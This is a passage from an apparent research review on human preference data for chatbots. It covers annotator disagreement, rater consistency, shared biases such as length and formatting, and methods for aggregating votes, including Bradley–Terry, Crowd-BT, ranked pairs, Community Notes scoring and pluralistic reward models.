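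Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for causes of disagreement in samples from MultiPref and a second dataset, HelpSteer2. Annotators had clearly disagreed on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers thought length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements they examined and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, formatting in 20% and 32%, and requests with more than one sensible interpretation in 20% and 22%. They also found factual errors and similar faults in the answers, which some annotators may have missed or thought minor, in 14% and 24%.

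Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes, not annotators' mistakes. They may underestimate mistakes, because their list of causes doesn't include carelessness. If an annotator clicked at random on the necklace question, their choice would look like a firm preference about length.

### Separating error from opinion

The framework from Chew and colleagues, which splits labelling error into item difficulty, annotators' stable leanings and passing circumstances, also has a version for tasks where people can hold different views. In that version, the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t is

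label = f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

If Ana is comparing two chatbot answers, the terms mean roughly the following:

- μⱼ is how much better one answer is in the view of annotators as a whole.
- δᵢⱼ is how far Ana's own lasting view of this pair differs from that.
- βⱼ is how hard the pair is for anyone to judge.
- ρᵢ is Ana's general tendency across pairs, such as overlooking factual errors.
- σᵢⱼₜ is whatever affected her on that occasion, such as tiredness.

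The δᵢⱼ term matters because it lets the truth differ between annotators. If a task has one right answer, any lasting difference between Ana's view and that answer is an error. Here, the truth for Ana is μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, so she makes an error only if her label doesn't express it.

Differences in taste therefore belong in δ and momentary carelessness in σ. For near-equal answers, μ is close to zero and so is δ for most people. Unclear instructions are harder to place. If Ana always takes "better" to mean "more informative", her choices will look just like those of someone who prefers informative answers. A project could test whether unclear instructions are causing disagreement by clarifying them for half its annotators and checking whether that half disagrees less.

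Asking people to label the same pair twice can separate some of the other causes. Suppose 100 people split 50–50 on a pair. If nearly all of them make the same choice a week later, they have a real difference of opinion. If about half of them switch, the answers are probably about equally good, or the voters were careless. A site that collects one vote per pair can't distinguish these cases.

Chew and colleagues tested their framework on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each decision. Two months later, they reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. The odds of error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items when "error" meant departing from the consensus, but about a third lower when it meant rejecting one's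 own earlier explanation.

The first of those results follows partly from the definition of ambiguity, because an item counted as ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it. The test also involved only four people and a question of logic, not preference. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that stable disagreement can come from a shared shortcut or a difference in expertise as well as from equally valid views.

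Annotators' individual habits do seem to be real. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained software to identify which of four people had produced a given label and explanation. It was right 57% of the time with one example and 96% with an average of 50, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of this accuracy came from how people write, so recognising someone's taste from votes alone would take many more examples.

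### Whether people stick to their choices

The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was small. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons in total after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from 57% to 79%. The rate was 73.9% for strong preferences and 58.6% for slight ones, but that gap could be due to chance. Participants could also choose "about the same", so some of the 24 changes may have been to a tie rather than to the other answer.

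Retests help researchers interpret disagreement between people. Two annotators with identical tastes would agree only about 68% of the time if each were as inconsistent as these participants. So 70% agreement is weak evidence that two annotators' tastes differ.

Other retests give different figures. SciArena's trained researchers repeated 94% of their votes. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were, then rated them again after a long delay with the order reversed. They gave exactly the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases. That sample is even smaller, and the annotators were judging similarity rather than preference.

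Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical answer more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of them. For example, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, the person seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These cases don't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers picked them for being inconsistent.

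Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't fully explain inconsistency, since people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. They also found that when annotators rated how harmful requests were, the less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Pure noise shouldn't push ratings in one direction. But the scale could produce part of this pattern, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

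### Committed people who still disagree

Even careful annotators can disagree a great deal. Zhao and colleagues, who also simulated careless votes on Chatbot Arena, recruited four computer science undergraduates interested in the subject, gave them unlimited time and let them ask for clarification. The students judged answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, on thesis, organisation, reasoning, perspectives and writing style.

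The researchers calculated Fleiss' kappa for each of these five qualities in each of four model pairings. The highest of the 20 scores was 0.27, 15 were below 0.10, and five were below zero. Four students are a tiny sample, and they judged separate qualities, whereas Arena visitors choose an overall winner. But carelessness probably doesn't explain scores this low. A site that removed voters for disagreeing with others on such questions could easily remove conscientious ones.

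Agreement with an outside standard can be much higher when one answer was designed to be worse. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. In 1,530 comparisons, practising attorneys preferred the answer meant to be better about 67% of the time. When the researchers combined the comparisons for each task, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. The average was only 0.15 when attorneys instead scored answers against a detailed checklist. Asking the students to judge five separate qualities may therefore have made them less reliable than asking them simply to choose the better answer.

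### When two groups of annotators disagree

Combining labels within a group doesn't remove disagreement between groups. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measured this with MultiPref, in which two paid crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. No volunteers took part. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, so Jha focused on the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other.

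The crowdworkers' label differed from the experts' on 23.6% of those pairs. The two groups picked opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs, and in the other disagreements one group called a tie and the other picked a winner. Jha calls 9.2% a minimum because unanimous pairs are probably easier. But the figure for the whole dataset depends on how one counts split groups. It falls to 2.5% if every split counts as a tie and rises to 29.8% if every split goes to the first answer.

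The crowdworkers weren't necessarily wrong when they disagreed with the experts. With only two experts per pair, Jha couldn't check how often one unanimous pair of experts would contradict another. In a second dataset, two groups with expertise disagreed about as much as the experts and crowdworkers did. On 246 answer pairs from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts gave different labels 30.5% of the time and named opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

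Near-equal answers don't obviously explain the gap either. Across all of MultiPref, crowdworkers and experts disagreed on 48% of pairs from closely matched models and 51% of pairs from models far apart in quality. But a strong model sometimes gives a weak answer, so the difference in quality between two models is only a rough guide to the difference between any two of their answers.

Experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order, despite disagreeing on individual comparisons. Such disagreements can change a ranking only if they favor one model more than another. Suppose experts prefer model X to model Y in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, and crowdworkers pick the opposite winner in 92 of the 1,000. If 46 of those reversals favor X and 46 favor Y, X still has 600 wins.

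The imbalance was small. When the group of annotators changed, a model's win rate varied with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, and the gap between two models' win rates varied with a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. Two models ranked next to each other, 0.8 points apart, therefore had a 38% chance of swapping places, though they didn't. Jha estimates a 28% chance that at least one of the six models would have moved.

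A longer ranking is more likely to change because its models are closer together. Ten models spread evenly over the same range would be about 2.2 points apart, which gives each neighbouring pair a 19.9% chance of swapping. There are nine such pairs, so the probability of at least one swap is 1 − 0.801⁹, or 0.86. With 20 models, it is above 0.999. This calculation assumes that shifts are independent and follow a bell curve, and six models are too few to test this properly. It also counts a single swap between neighbours as a change, so a ranking that changes in this way may still separate strong models from weak ones.

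### Why a reward model may not be so lucky

A reward model learns from the text of each pair as well as from which answer won, so label reversals that cancel out in a ranking can still affect the reward model. Suppose the crowdworkers reverse 92 labels because they like longer answers, and models X and Y each wrote the longer answer in half of those pairs. The ranking doesn't change, but the reward model gets 92 extra examples of the longer answer winning.

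Random reversals would do less damage than reversals that follow a pattern the reward model can learn. If 80% of people prefer an answer and 9.2% of labels flip at random, that answer's share of the labels falls to about 74%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 1.39 to 1.07, but the better answer still scores higher.

Jha suggests that reward models are at risk but didn't train any. Jha tested three AI judges, language models that compare answers in place of people. The judges agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts' majority, so a judge's measured accuracy depends partly on whose labels the developer treats as correct.

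The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained were too decisive. One trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave the answer it scored higher a 79% chance of winning, on average, when no annotator had rejected the majority's choice, and a 66% chance when most annotators had called a tie. It scored pairs that divided people much like pairs on which they agreed. A chatbot trained with this model could therefore earn nearly as much reward for pleasing one side as for pleasing everyone. Training on every individual label reduced the model's confidence overall but didn't fix this problem, so developers may need other statistical remedies.

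In *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), 25 people judged each of 500 pairs of answers to requests with no single right answer, and they often disagreed. Reward models' scores correlated less with the average human judgement when people rated the two answers similarly or disagreed with each other. Some of that drop is expected, because correlations usually fall when the human scores are close together.

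### Biases that raters share

Disagreement at least reveals that something needs explaining. A bias that most raters share is harder to notice, because it makes their labels agree.

Length is the best-known example. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), 94 paid participants rated answers they either read or heard. Longer answers got higher ratings in both formats, especially in text. Extra length can be useful, so preferring longer answers isn't always a bias. But in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, the winning answers were systematically longer even though preference was negatively associated with qualities that matter for safety.

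The size of the effect varies. In the data used in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and length, sentiment and politeness each had limited influence on their own. People also disagree about length, as the necklace question showed, so many may dislike long answers even when the average preference favours them.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of volunteers and paid workers. The researchers used software to find recurring differences between answers in seven datasets, then estimated how each difference related to an answer's chance of being preferred. They held length constant and tried to leave out questions with an objectively correct answer. The table gives some of their results, in percentage points.

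| Feature of the answer | Who judged it | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Headings, lists and bold text | Arena visitors (unpaid) | +19 |
| Refuses the request | Arena visitors (unpaid) | −31 |
| Definite and unqualified | Reddit users (unpaid) | +8 |
| Uncertain or evasive | HH-RLHF crowdworkers (paid) | −14 |
| Helps with a violent or illegal request | HH-RLHF crowdworkers (paid) | −14 |
| Takes a definite stance instead of staying neutral | PRISM participants (paid) | −8 |
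| Optimistic, with no criticism | Community Alignment annotators (paid) | +12 |

These are correlations, and the datasets contain different questions and answers, so the differences between rows may have nothing to do with pay. The Reddit votes were also on comments by other users, not on chatbot answers.

Confidence seems to appeal to both volunteers and paid workers, since Reddit users favoured definite answers and HH-RLHF crowdworkers marked down hesitant ones. But PRISM participants, who often discussed controversial subjects, disliked chatbots that took a firm stance. Length probably affects both groups too, although the direct evidence comes mainly from paid participants. Termignon and colleagues say that compar:IA's unpaid voters may favour longer, more confident and emoji-rich answers.

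Formatting has a large effect on Arena visitors' preferences. Paid annotators notice it too, but they often disagreed about it in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The clearest difference is in attitudes to refusals. Arena visitors strongly disliked them and sometimes preferred toxic content, while HH-RLHF crowdworkers preferred a refusal to help with a violent or illegal request. A developer who mixes the two datasets may be training a model on contradictory preferences.

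The evidence on flattery is weaker. The closest result in the table is the preference for optimism without criticism, but an answer can be optimistic about a holiday plan without flattering the person who made it. Volunteers may be more vulnerable to flattery than paid annotators because an Arena visitor might ask for feedback on their own poem, while a paid annotator often judges feedback on a stranger's. A fair test would show both groups the same praise and criticism of their own work and of other people's.

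The way a site presents answers can also bias preferences. Participants in *Same Words, Different Judgments* favoured whichever answer came second, which a project can balance out by randomising the order. Termignon and colleagues warn that voters may prefer a model that responds faster. That could affect visitors to a live site but not paid workers reading stored answers.

### What carries over from citizen science

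Accuracy figures are the least applicable to preference data. Snapshot Serengeti could score its volunteers because experts could identify the animal in nearly every image they reviewed. In MultiPref, two screened experts disagreed on half the pairs, so a volunteer's "accuracy" would depend heavily on which expert did the scoring.

Findings about attention carry over better, because a project can test whether someone is reading without knowing what they ought to prefer. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, 5 of the 53 people who read the answers failed an attention check, as did 7 of the 53 who listened. Participants also got faster over time, which could reflect practice or declining care. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included pairs of identical answers, and annotators gave these pairs the maximum similarity score in 46 of 48 judgements. A preference site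 could also include identical pairs and check who rates one answer as much better than the other. Passing such a test shows that someone was paying attention, but not that they have a stable preference.

Like volunteers on tasks with right answers, people who vote on chatbots contribute unevenly and often leave early, though contributions are more concentrated on some sites than on others.

The citizen science project Snapshot Serengeti could use split votes to decide which images to send to an expert, because the expert could often identify the animal. This method needs particular care with preference data. A split over the two necklace answers may already be the correct result, and an expert would only add another vote.

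## How should conflicting preferences be combined?

Developers have to turn split votes, like the one over the two necklace answers, into a score or a ranking before they can use them. Every method involves a choice about whose preferences count. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, treats all voters alike. Other methods give less weight to people who seem unreliable, favour answers that opposing groups both like, or keep each group's preferences separate.

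### The Bradley–Terry model

Suppose chatbot A beats B in two votes out of three, so the odds that A wins are 2 to 1. B beats C in three votes out of four, odds of 3 to 1, and nobody has compared A with C. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that odds multiply, so A should beat C with odds of 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time.

If odds always multiply, one number per chatbot is enough to predict every contest. Pick any chatbot as a reference, and let πᵢ be the odds that chatbot i beats it. The odds that i beats j are the odds that i beats the reference times the odds that the reference beats j, or πᵢ × 1/πⱼ. As a probability, this is

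P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Researchers usually work with the score sᵢ = ln πᵢ, which turns the formula into

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(sⱼ − sᵢ))

The chance of winning depends only on the gap between two scores. With a gap of 0, each chatbot has a 50% chance, and with a gap of 1, the higher-scoring chatbot has a 73% chance. Reward models use the same formula to score individual answers instead of whole chatbots.

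The odds from real votes rarely multiply exactly, so developers choose the scores that would have made the recorded votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Suppose A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, each by 60 votes to 40. The best scores are about 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C. These scores give A a 57% chance of beating B and a 63% chance of beating C, although A actually won 60% of the votes against each. But the predicted total wins match the actual totals of 120 for A, 100 for B and 80 for C.

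*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested the multiplication rule on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. The rule closely predicted direct contests between unrelated models from their results against shared opponents, but it worked less well for closely related models. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied only 60.3%. One likely reason is that people judge very similar answers on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more often. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, but it matters more to a company that wants to know how much a new version improves on the old one.

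Voters can also call a tie, which the basic formula doesn't allow. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Chatbot Arena in effect gives each model half a win. Another option is to drop ties. If model A has 60 wins, 20 losses and 20 ties against model B, half-wins give A a 70% win rate and a score gap of 0.85, while dropping the ties gives 75% and a gap of 1.10.

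*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes two models that give ties their own probability. In one of them, Davidson's, the chances of a win for i, a win for j and a tie are in the proportions

√(πᵢ/πⱼ) : √(πⱼ/πᵢ) : ν

where ν reflects how readily people call a tie. If ν is 1 and i is a 4-to-1 favourite, the proportions are 2 : 0.5 : 1, so i wins 57% of the time, j wins 14% and 29% are ties. If the two are equal, a third of votes are ties. A tie is therefore evidence that two models are close. The choice of method can affect results. Bakshi and colleagues estimated that votes between versions of the same model were as lopsided as if the score gap were 37% larger when they dropped ties, but only 21% larger with Davidson's model.

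### What it assumes about voters

The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the voter, so it gives the same result whether everyone picks A 70% of the time or 70% of people always pick A. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this makes annotators interchangeable and treats their disagreements as noise around a shared truth.

When people really disagree, the Bradley–Terry model acts as a debatable voting rule. Suppose 55 of 100 people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C. But if people compare every pair equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks B first, because B wins 72.5% of its comparisons on average (45% against A and 100% against C), while A wins 55%.

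Halpern and colleagues prove that this happens in general. With unlimited votes and a score for each answer that can be set independently, Bradley–Terry orders answers by their average win rate, a rule called the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves a similar result for people who differ in ways the developer can't see. The Borda count may be a reasonable rule. In the example, B is nobody's last choice, and a compromise may suit a chatbot that serves everyone. Critics object that the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

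Developers often clean the data before training by taking the majority label for each pair. In the example, this changes the winner to A, because A wins both of its contests.

Near-copies of an answer can also change which answer wins. C could be a slightly worse paraphrase of B. With only A and B, A would win 55 to 45, but adding C puts B on top even though nobody has changed their mind. This is realistic because language models often give several versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, though someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

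### Giving each voter a reliability

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, added voters to the model. Their method, Crowd-BT, combines Bradley–Terry with the idea behind Dawid–Skene, which estimates people's error rates without known answers. It gives each voter k a reliability ηₖ (the Greek letter eta), the probability that they report the model's ordering instead of its opposite:

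P(k picks i over j) = ηₖ × P(i beats j) + (1 − ηₖ) × P(j beats i)

If η is 1, the method is ordinary Bradley–Terry. As in Space Warps, votes from someone who guesses at random (η = 0.5) have no effect, and the method reverses the votes of someone who is always wrong (η = 0).

Crowd-BT doesn't need several people to judge the same pair of answers, because it links votes on different questions through the models' scores. That makes it a good candidate for a site like Chatbot Arena, where most pairs get a single vote, but it is risky to use when the votes are matters of taste.

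Suppose Ana always picks the shorter answer, in a crowd that mostly likes longer ones, and the current scores give the longer answer a 90% chance of winning. The model's probability for each of Ana's votes is

η × 0.1 + (1 − η) × 0.9 = 0.9 − 0.8η

Maximum likelihood estimation sets η to the value that makes her votes most probable, which is 0. The method then treats her vote for a short answer as a perfectly reliable person's vote for the long one. If she picked the shorter answer only 80% of the time, her η would be 0.125, and her votes would still push the scores in the wrong direction.

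Crowd-BT can erase a minority's preferences. If 70 people always prefer the longer answer and 30 always prefer the shorter, Bradley–Terry gives the longer one a 70% chance of winning. Crowd-BT gives the 30 an η near 0 and reverses their votes, so the data looks unanimous. Even a 51 to 49 split could end up looking nearly unanimous, because the method judges the other side's votes against whichever side starts slightly ahead.

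Chen and colleagues designed Crowd-BT for questions with a right answer, where a wrong answer is a sign of malice or misunderstanding. They tested it on 491 documents with known reading levels. In 12,728 comparisons, 624 paid crowdworkers said which of two passages was harder to read. Crowd-BT's best ranking put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for Bradley–Terry and 67.0% for taking majority votes first. The gains were small, but the annotators were already fairly good.

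The gain was larger in simulations with worse annotators who were still right 67% of the time on average, where Crowd-BT raised accuracy from Bradley–Terry's 80% to 87%. When the average annotator was right only 33% of the time, Crowd-BT reached 11%, worse than Bradley–Terry's 17%, because it treated the majority's wrong answers as correct. Testing each annotator on five pairs with known answers raised Crowd-BT's accuracy to 90%, but no such test exists for matters of taste, such as whether short answers are better.

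Crowd-BT also needs a reasonable number of votes from each person. The annotators in the reading test averaged about 20 each, while identifiers on Chatbot Arena averaged about three. If careful voters pick the stronger model 60% of the time, about 6% of those who vote three times will pick the weaker one every time and look completely unreliable. Keeping η at or above 0.5 would prevent reversals, but people with unusual tastes would then have no influence. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) still uses Crowd-BT as a baseline, and *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) proposes another version of Bradley–Terry with a quality estimate for each rater.

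### Spotting careless users with unequal models

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. The company can't slip in test questions, because users write their own. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest generating one answer with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. An attentive user should pick the stronger model's answer more often, while someone who clicks at random will pick it half the time. In their model,

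P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

where μ is how often a fully attentive person would pick it, and η is the user's attentiveness. Here an η of 0 means random clicking, whereas in Crowd-BT it means always being wrong. If μ is 0.8, a user who picks the stronger model 80% of the time has an η of 1, and one who picks it 65% of the time has an η of 0.5. The method estimates how attentiveness varies across users, then discards votes from people who seem careless.

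Votes alone can't show both how attentive a user is and how often the stronger model gives the better answer (μ). A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive when μ is 0.6, or mostly guessing when μ is 1. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is known and the same for all users, and suggest estimating it from a few dozen expert labels.

That is a strong assumption. Someone who asks easy questions that both models answer well might pick the stronger model only 55% of the time, which gives an η of 0.17 if μ is 0.8. Someone who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers might do the same, and both people would look careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking their questions into account, which would help more with the first person than the second.

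Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 votes each. Attentive users always chose the answer that an existing reward model scored higher. Cai and Li trained a language model twice, once on all the votes and once without those from the 20% of users who seemed least attentive. In four main tests, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against its original version from 63% to 67%, 58% to 64%, 67% to 73% and 67% to 68%. When the two answers came from the same model, the win rate stayed at 59%, because careful and careless users both split their votes evenly.

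These results show that the method can find random clickers when random clicking is the only problem. Every simulated user had the same taste, so the test couldn't measure how often the method would remove careful people with different preferences.

### Ranked pairs

OpenAssistant asked several volunteers to rank the same replies, then had to merge their rankings. A majority vote on each pair can produce a cycle, even if every individual is consistent. Suppose nine people rank three answers:

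| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

Answer A beats answer B by 6 votes to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so whichever answer the project puts first, a majority prefers another one.

Kilcher and colleagues used a variant of ranked pairs, a method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. It works as follows:

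1. Sort the majority preferences from strongest to weakest. Here the order is B over C (7 votes), A over B (6) and C over A (5).
2. Accept them one at a time, but skip any that would complete a cycle. The method accepts the first two and skips C over A.
3. Read off the ranking, which is A, B, C.

Ranked pairs overrides the weakest majority and keeps the others. Bradley–Terry would give A and B equal scores, because each won 10 of its 18 comparisons. Ranked pairs also resists near-copies. In the earlier paraphrase example, it ranks A first with or without C.

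This method helps less when there are few rankers, as on OpenAssistant. If three people's rankings of three replies produce a cycle, every majority in it must be 2 to 1, so none is weaker than the others and an arbitrary tie-break decides. The final ranking also doesn't show how close the votes were, since a reply that wins 5 to 4 is placed above its rival just like one that wins 9 to 0.

A single merged ranking made more sense for OpenAssistant than it would for a site where people vote for whatever they like. OpenAssistant instructed volunteers to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first and to set aside personal beliefs, so some of their disagreements were errors rather than differences in taste.

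Another way to handle a cycle is to choose among the answers at random. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, which set the probabilities so that no alternative beats the random choice on average. For the nine people above, a chatbot would give answer A 56% of the time, C 33% and B 11%. This preserves some of the disagreement, but the same user could get different answers to the same question.

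### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Community Notes is a fact-checking system on the social network X. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta, TikTok and Google now use similar systems.

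The core of the system predicts user u's rating of note n, from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful":

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is a baseline that applies to every rating.
- iᵤ is how generous the user tends to be.
- iₙ is how helpful people find the note regardless of their viewpoint.
- fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints.

The system uses matrix factorisation to find the numbers that best fit all the ratings. People who rate notes alike get similar values of fᵤ, without anyone labelling them as left or right. If the user and the note are on the same side, fᵤ × fₙ is positive and raises the predicted rating. Because this term accounts for one-sided support, only broader approval raises iₙ. X's standard threshold for showing a note is an iₙ of about 0.40. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content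 Moderation* (2026), a note at −0.08 or below counts as not helpful, and a note between the two thresholds needs more ratings.

Suppose 800 raters sit at +1 on the scale and 200 at −1. The baseline is 0.35, and everyone is equally generous. Ignoring the penalties that the real system uses to keep its estimates stable, two notes would score as follows:

| | Helpful votes from the 800 | Helpful votes from the 200 | All helpful votes | iₙ |
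|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note P | 95% | 15% | 79% | 0.20 |
| Note Q | 76% | 76% | 76% | 0.41 |

P has more support overall, but X would show only Q. The smaller group has as much influence as the larger one, unlike in a majority vote.

The drawback is that the system rarely reaches a decision. Selvam and colleagues found that by January 2025, 60% of all ratings were "helpful", but only 7.9% of notes had qualified to appear publicly and 88.1% still needed more ratings. An accurate note may never appear if one side dislikes it.

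The system also accounts for only one kind of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second scale, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that were neutral on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, but a minority whose views don't line up with left and right may still get no special protection.

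Coordinated users can manipulate the system too. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes, estimate that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push as many as 10.7% of lower-scoring notes over the threshold. They studied only the core formula, without X's other safeguards, and have since added defences against such manipulation.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes, but does not test, training a reward model to predict how different kinds of people would rate a note, then using the iₙ calculated from those predictions as the reward for an AI that writes notes. The same method could reward chatbots for political answers that both sides find fair. It makes less sense for poems, where one that half of readers love may be better than one nobody minds. It also needs much more overlap in what people rate than Chatbot Arena has. Andreou and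 Sirivianos, for example, kept only notes with at least five ratings and people who had given at least ten ratings.

### Keeping groups' preferences separate

A developer doesn't have to combine conflicting preferences if the chatbot can treat people differently. Suppose 60% of users like long answers and 40% like short ones. A single reward model will favour long answers and please 60% of users. A chatbot that predicts each user's preference with 80% accuracy will please 80%. With only 55% accuracy, it will please fewer users than if it gave everyone long answers.

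Some methods train a separate reward model for each known group, such as an age group or a country. Others learn individual tastes from votes. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a few scoring functions that everyone shares and gives each annotator their own weights. For example, one function might measure detail and another warmth. Say Ana's weights are 0.2 for detail and 0.8 for warmth, and Ben's are 0.9 and 0.1. An answer that scores 3 for detail and 1 for warmth is worth 1.4 to Ana and 2.8 to Ben. If the two scores are swapped, it is worth 2.6 to Ana and 1.2 to Ben. Everyone's votes help train the shared functions, so each person needs to supply fewer votes than they would for a model of their own.

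*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes another method, which predicts a range of scores for an answer without knowing who belongs to which group. If half of people would score an answer at 3 and half at −1, an ordinary model might give it a 1, the same as an answer that everyone finds slightly good. A model that predicts the range can flag the first answer as divisive.

The main obstacle is that many volunteer datasets don't record enough about each person. One comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish indifference from strong opposing preferences, but Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two can be enough under certain assumptions. Using two requires knowing which votes came from the same person. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) notes that an earlier method needs to know which annotator gave each label, and proposes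 a method for anonymised feedback.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) gives some evidence that accounting for group differences helps. On a task of ranking options as different demographic groups would, one method that combined separate feedback from each group got an average alignment score of 0.58, compared with 0.38 for a baseline trained on population averages. The baseline also used a different training method, so the way of combining preferences may not explain the whole gap.

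None of these methods can make up for people who never took part. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the methods can't correct unrepresentative feedback, repair mislabelled groups or recover options that nobody got to judge. If OpenAssistant's few female volunteers had unusual tastes, a separate model for women would reproduce those tastes instead of the tastes of women in general.

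### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Data needed | Unskilled voters | Minorities | Coordinated voting | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Pairwise votes, with no need to identify voters | Count as much as anyone | Narrow the score gaps but get no scores of their own | Weak | Ranking models by average appeal |
| Crowd-BT | Many votes from each identifiable person | Lose influence | May count in reverse | Can catch a few cheats, but a majority of cheats takes over | Questions with a right answer |
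| Unequal models | Many votes from each identifiable person, and a known win rate | Removed | May be removed as careless | Weak, since cheats who favour the stronger model look attentive | Finding random clickers on a live chatbot |
| Ranked pairs | Several rankings of the same answers | Count as much as anyone | Outvoted | Weak when few people rank each set | Merging rankings of a few answers |
| Community Notes | Many ratings per item and per person | Need separate filters | Protected if they differ along the main divide | Better than a majority vote, but beatable | Politically contested answers |
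| Group-specific models | Group labels or several votes per person | May look like a group with its own taste | Get their own scores | Weak in small groups | Chatbots that adapt to the user |

The column on coordinated voting is only partly based on tests. Selvam and colleagues tested Community Notes, and Zhao, Rush and Goyal simulated attacks on Arena's rankings, but the other entries are inferences from how the methods work.

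No study described here compares all six methods on the same volunteer votes. The Crowd-BT reading test and the experiment by Hosseini and colleagues both used paid workers and questions with right answers. The Hosseini results show how much the choice of rule can matter. Their votes-only ranking, which counted how many majority contests each item won, had a correlation of 0.13 with the true order. Using each item's worst head-to-head result instead raised the correlation to 0.40. Neither experiment included ranked pairs or tested what happens to people with minority tastes.

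A useful comparison of methods for combining votes would need volunteers who each vote many times on overlapping sets of chatbot answers. Researchers could add simulated careless and coordinated voters, run every method on the same data, and check how well each one predicts held-out votes. They should report the results for majority and minority voters separately, because a method that reverses the votes of 30% of people could still predict the votes of the other 70% very well.

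## What have volunteers produced for training AI models?

Volunteers have written conversations, corrected each other's answers and cast preference votes, all of which developers have used to train AI models. On some tests, models trained on this data beat models trained on data from paid contributors. But the datasets also differ in who wrote the answers, what the instructions said and how thoroughly the data was checked, so the results don't show what difference pay makes.

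### How OpenAssistant worked

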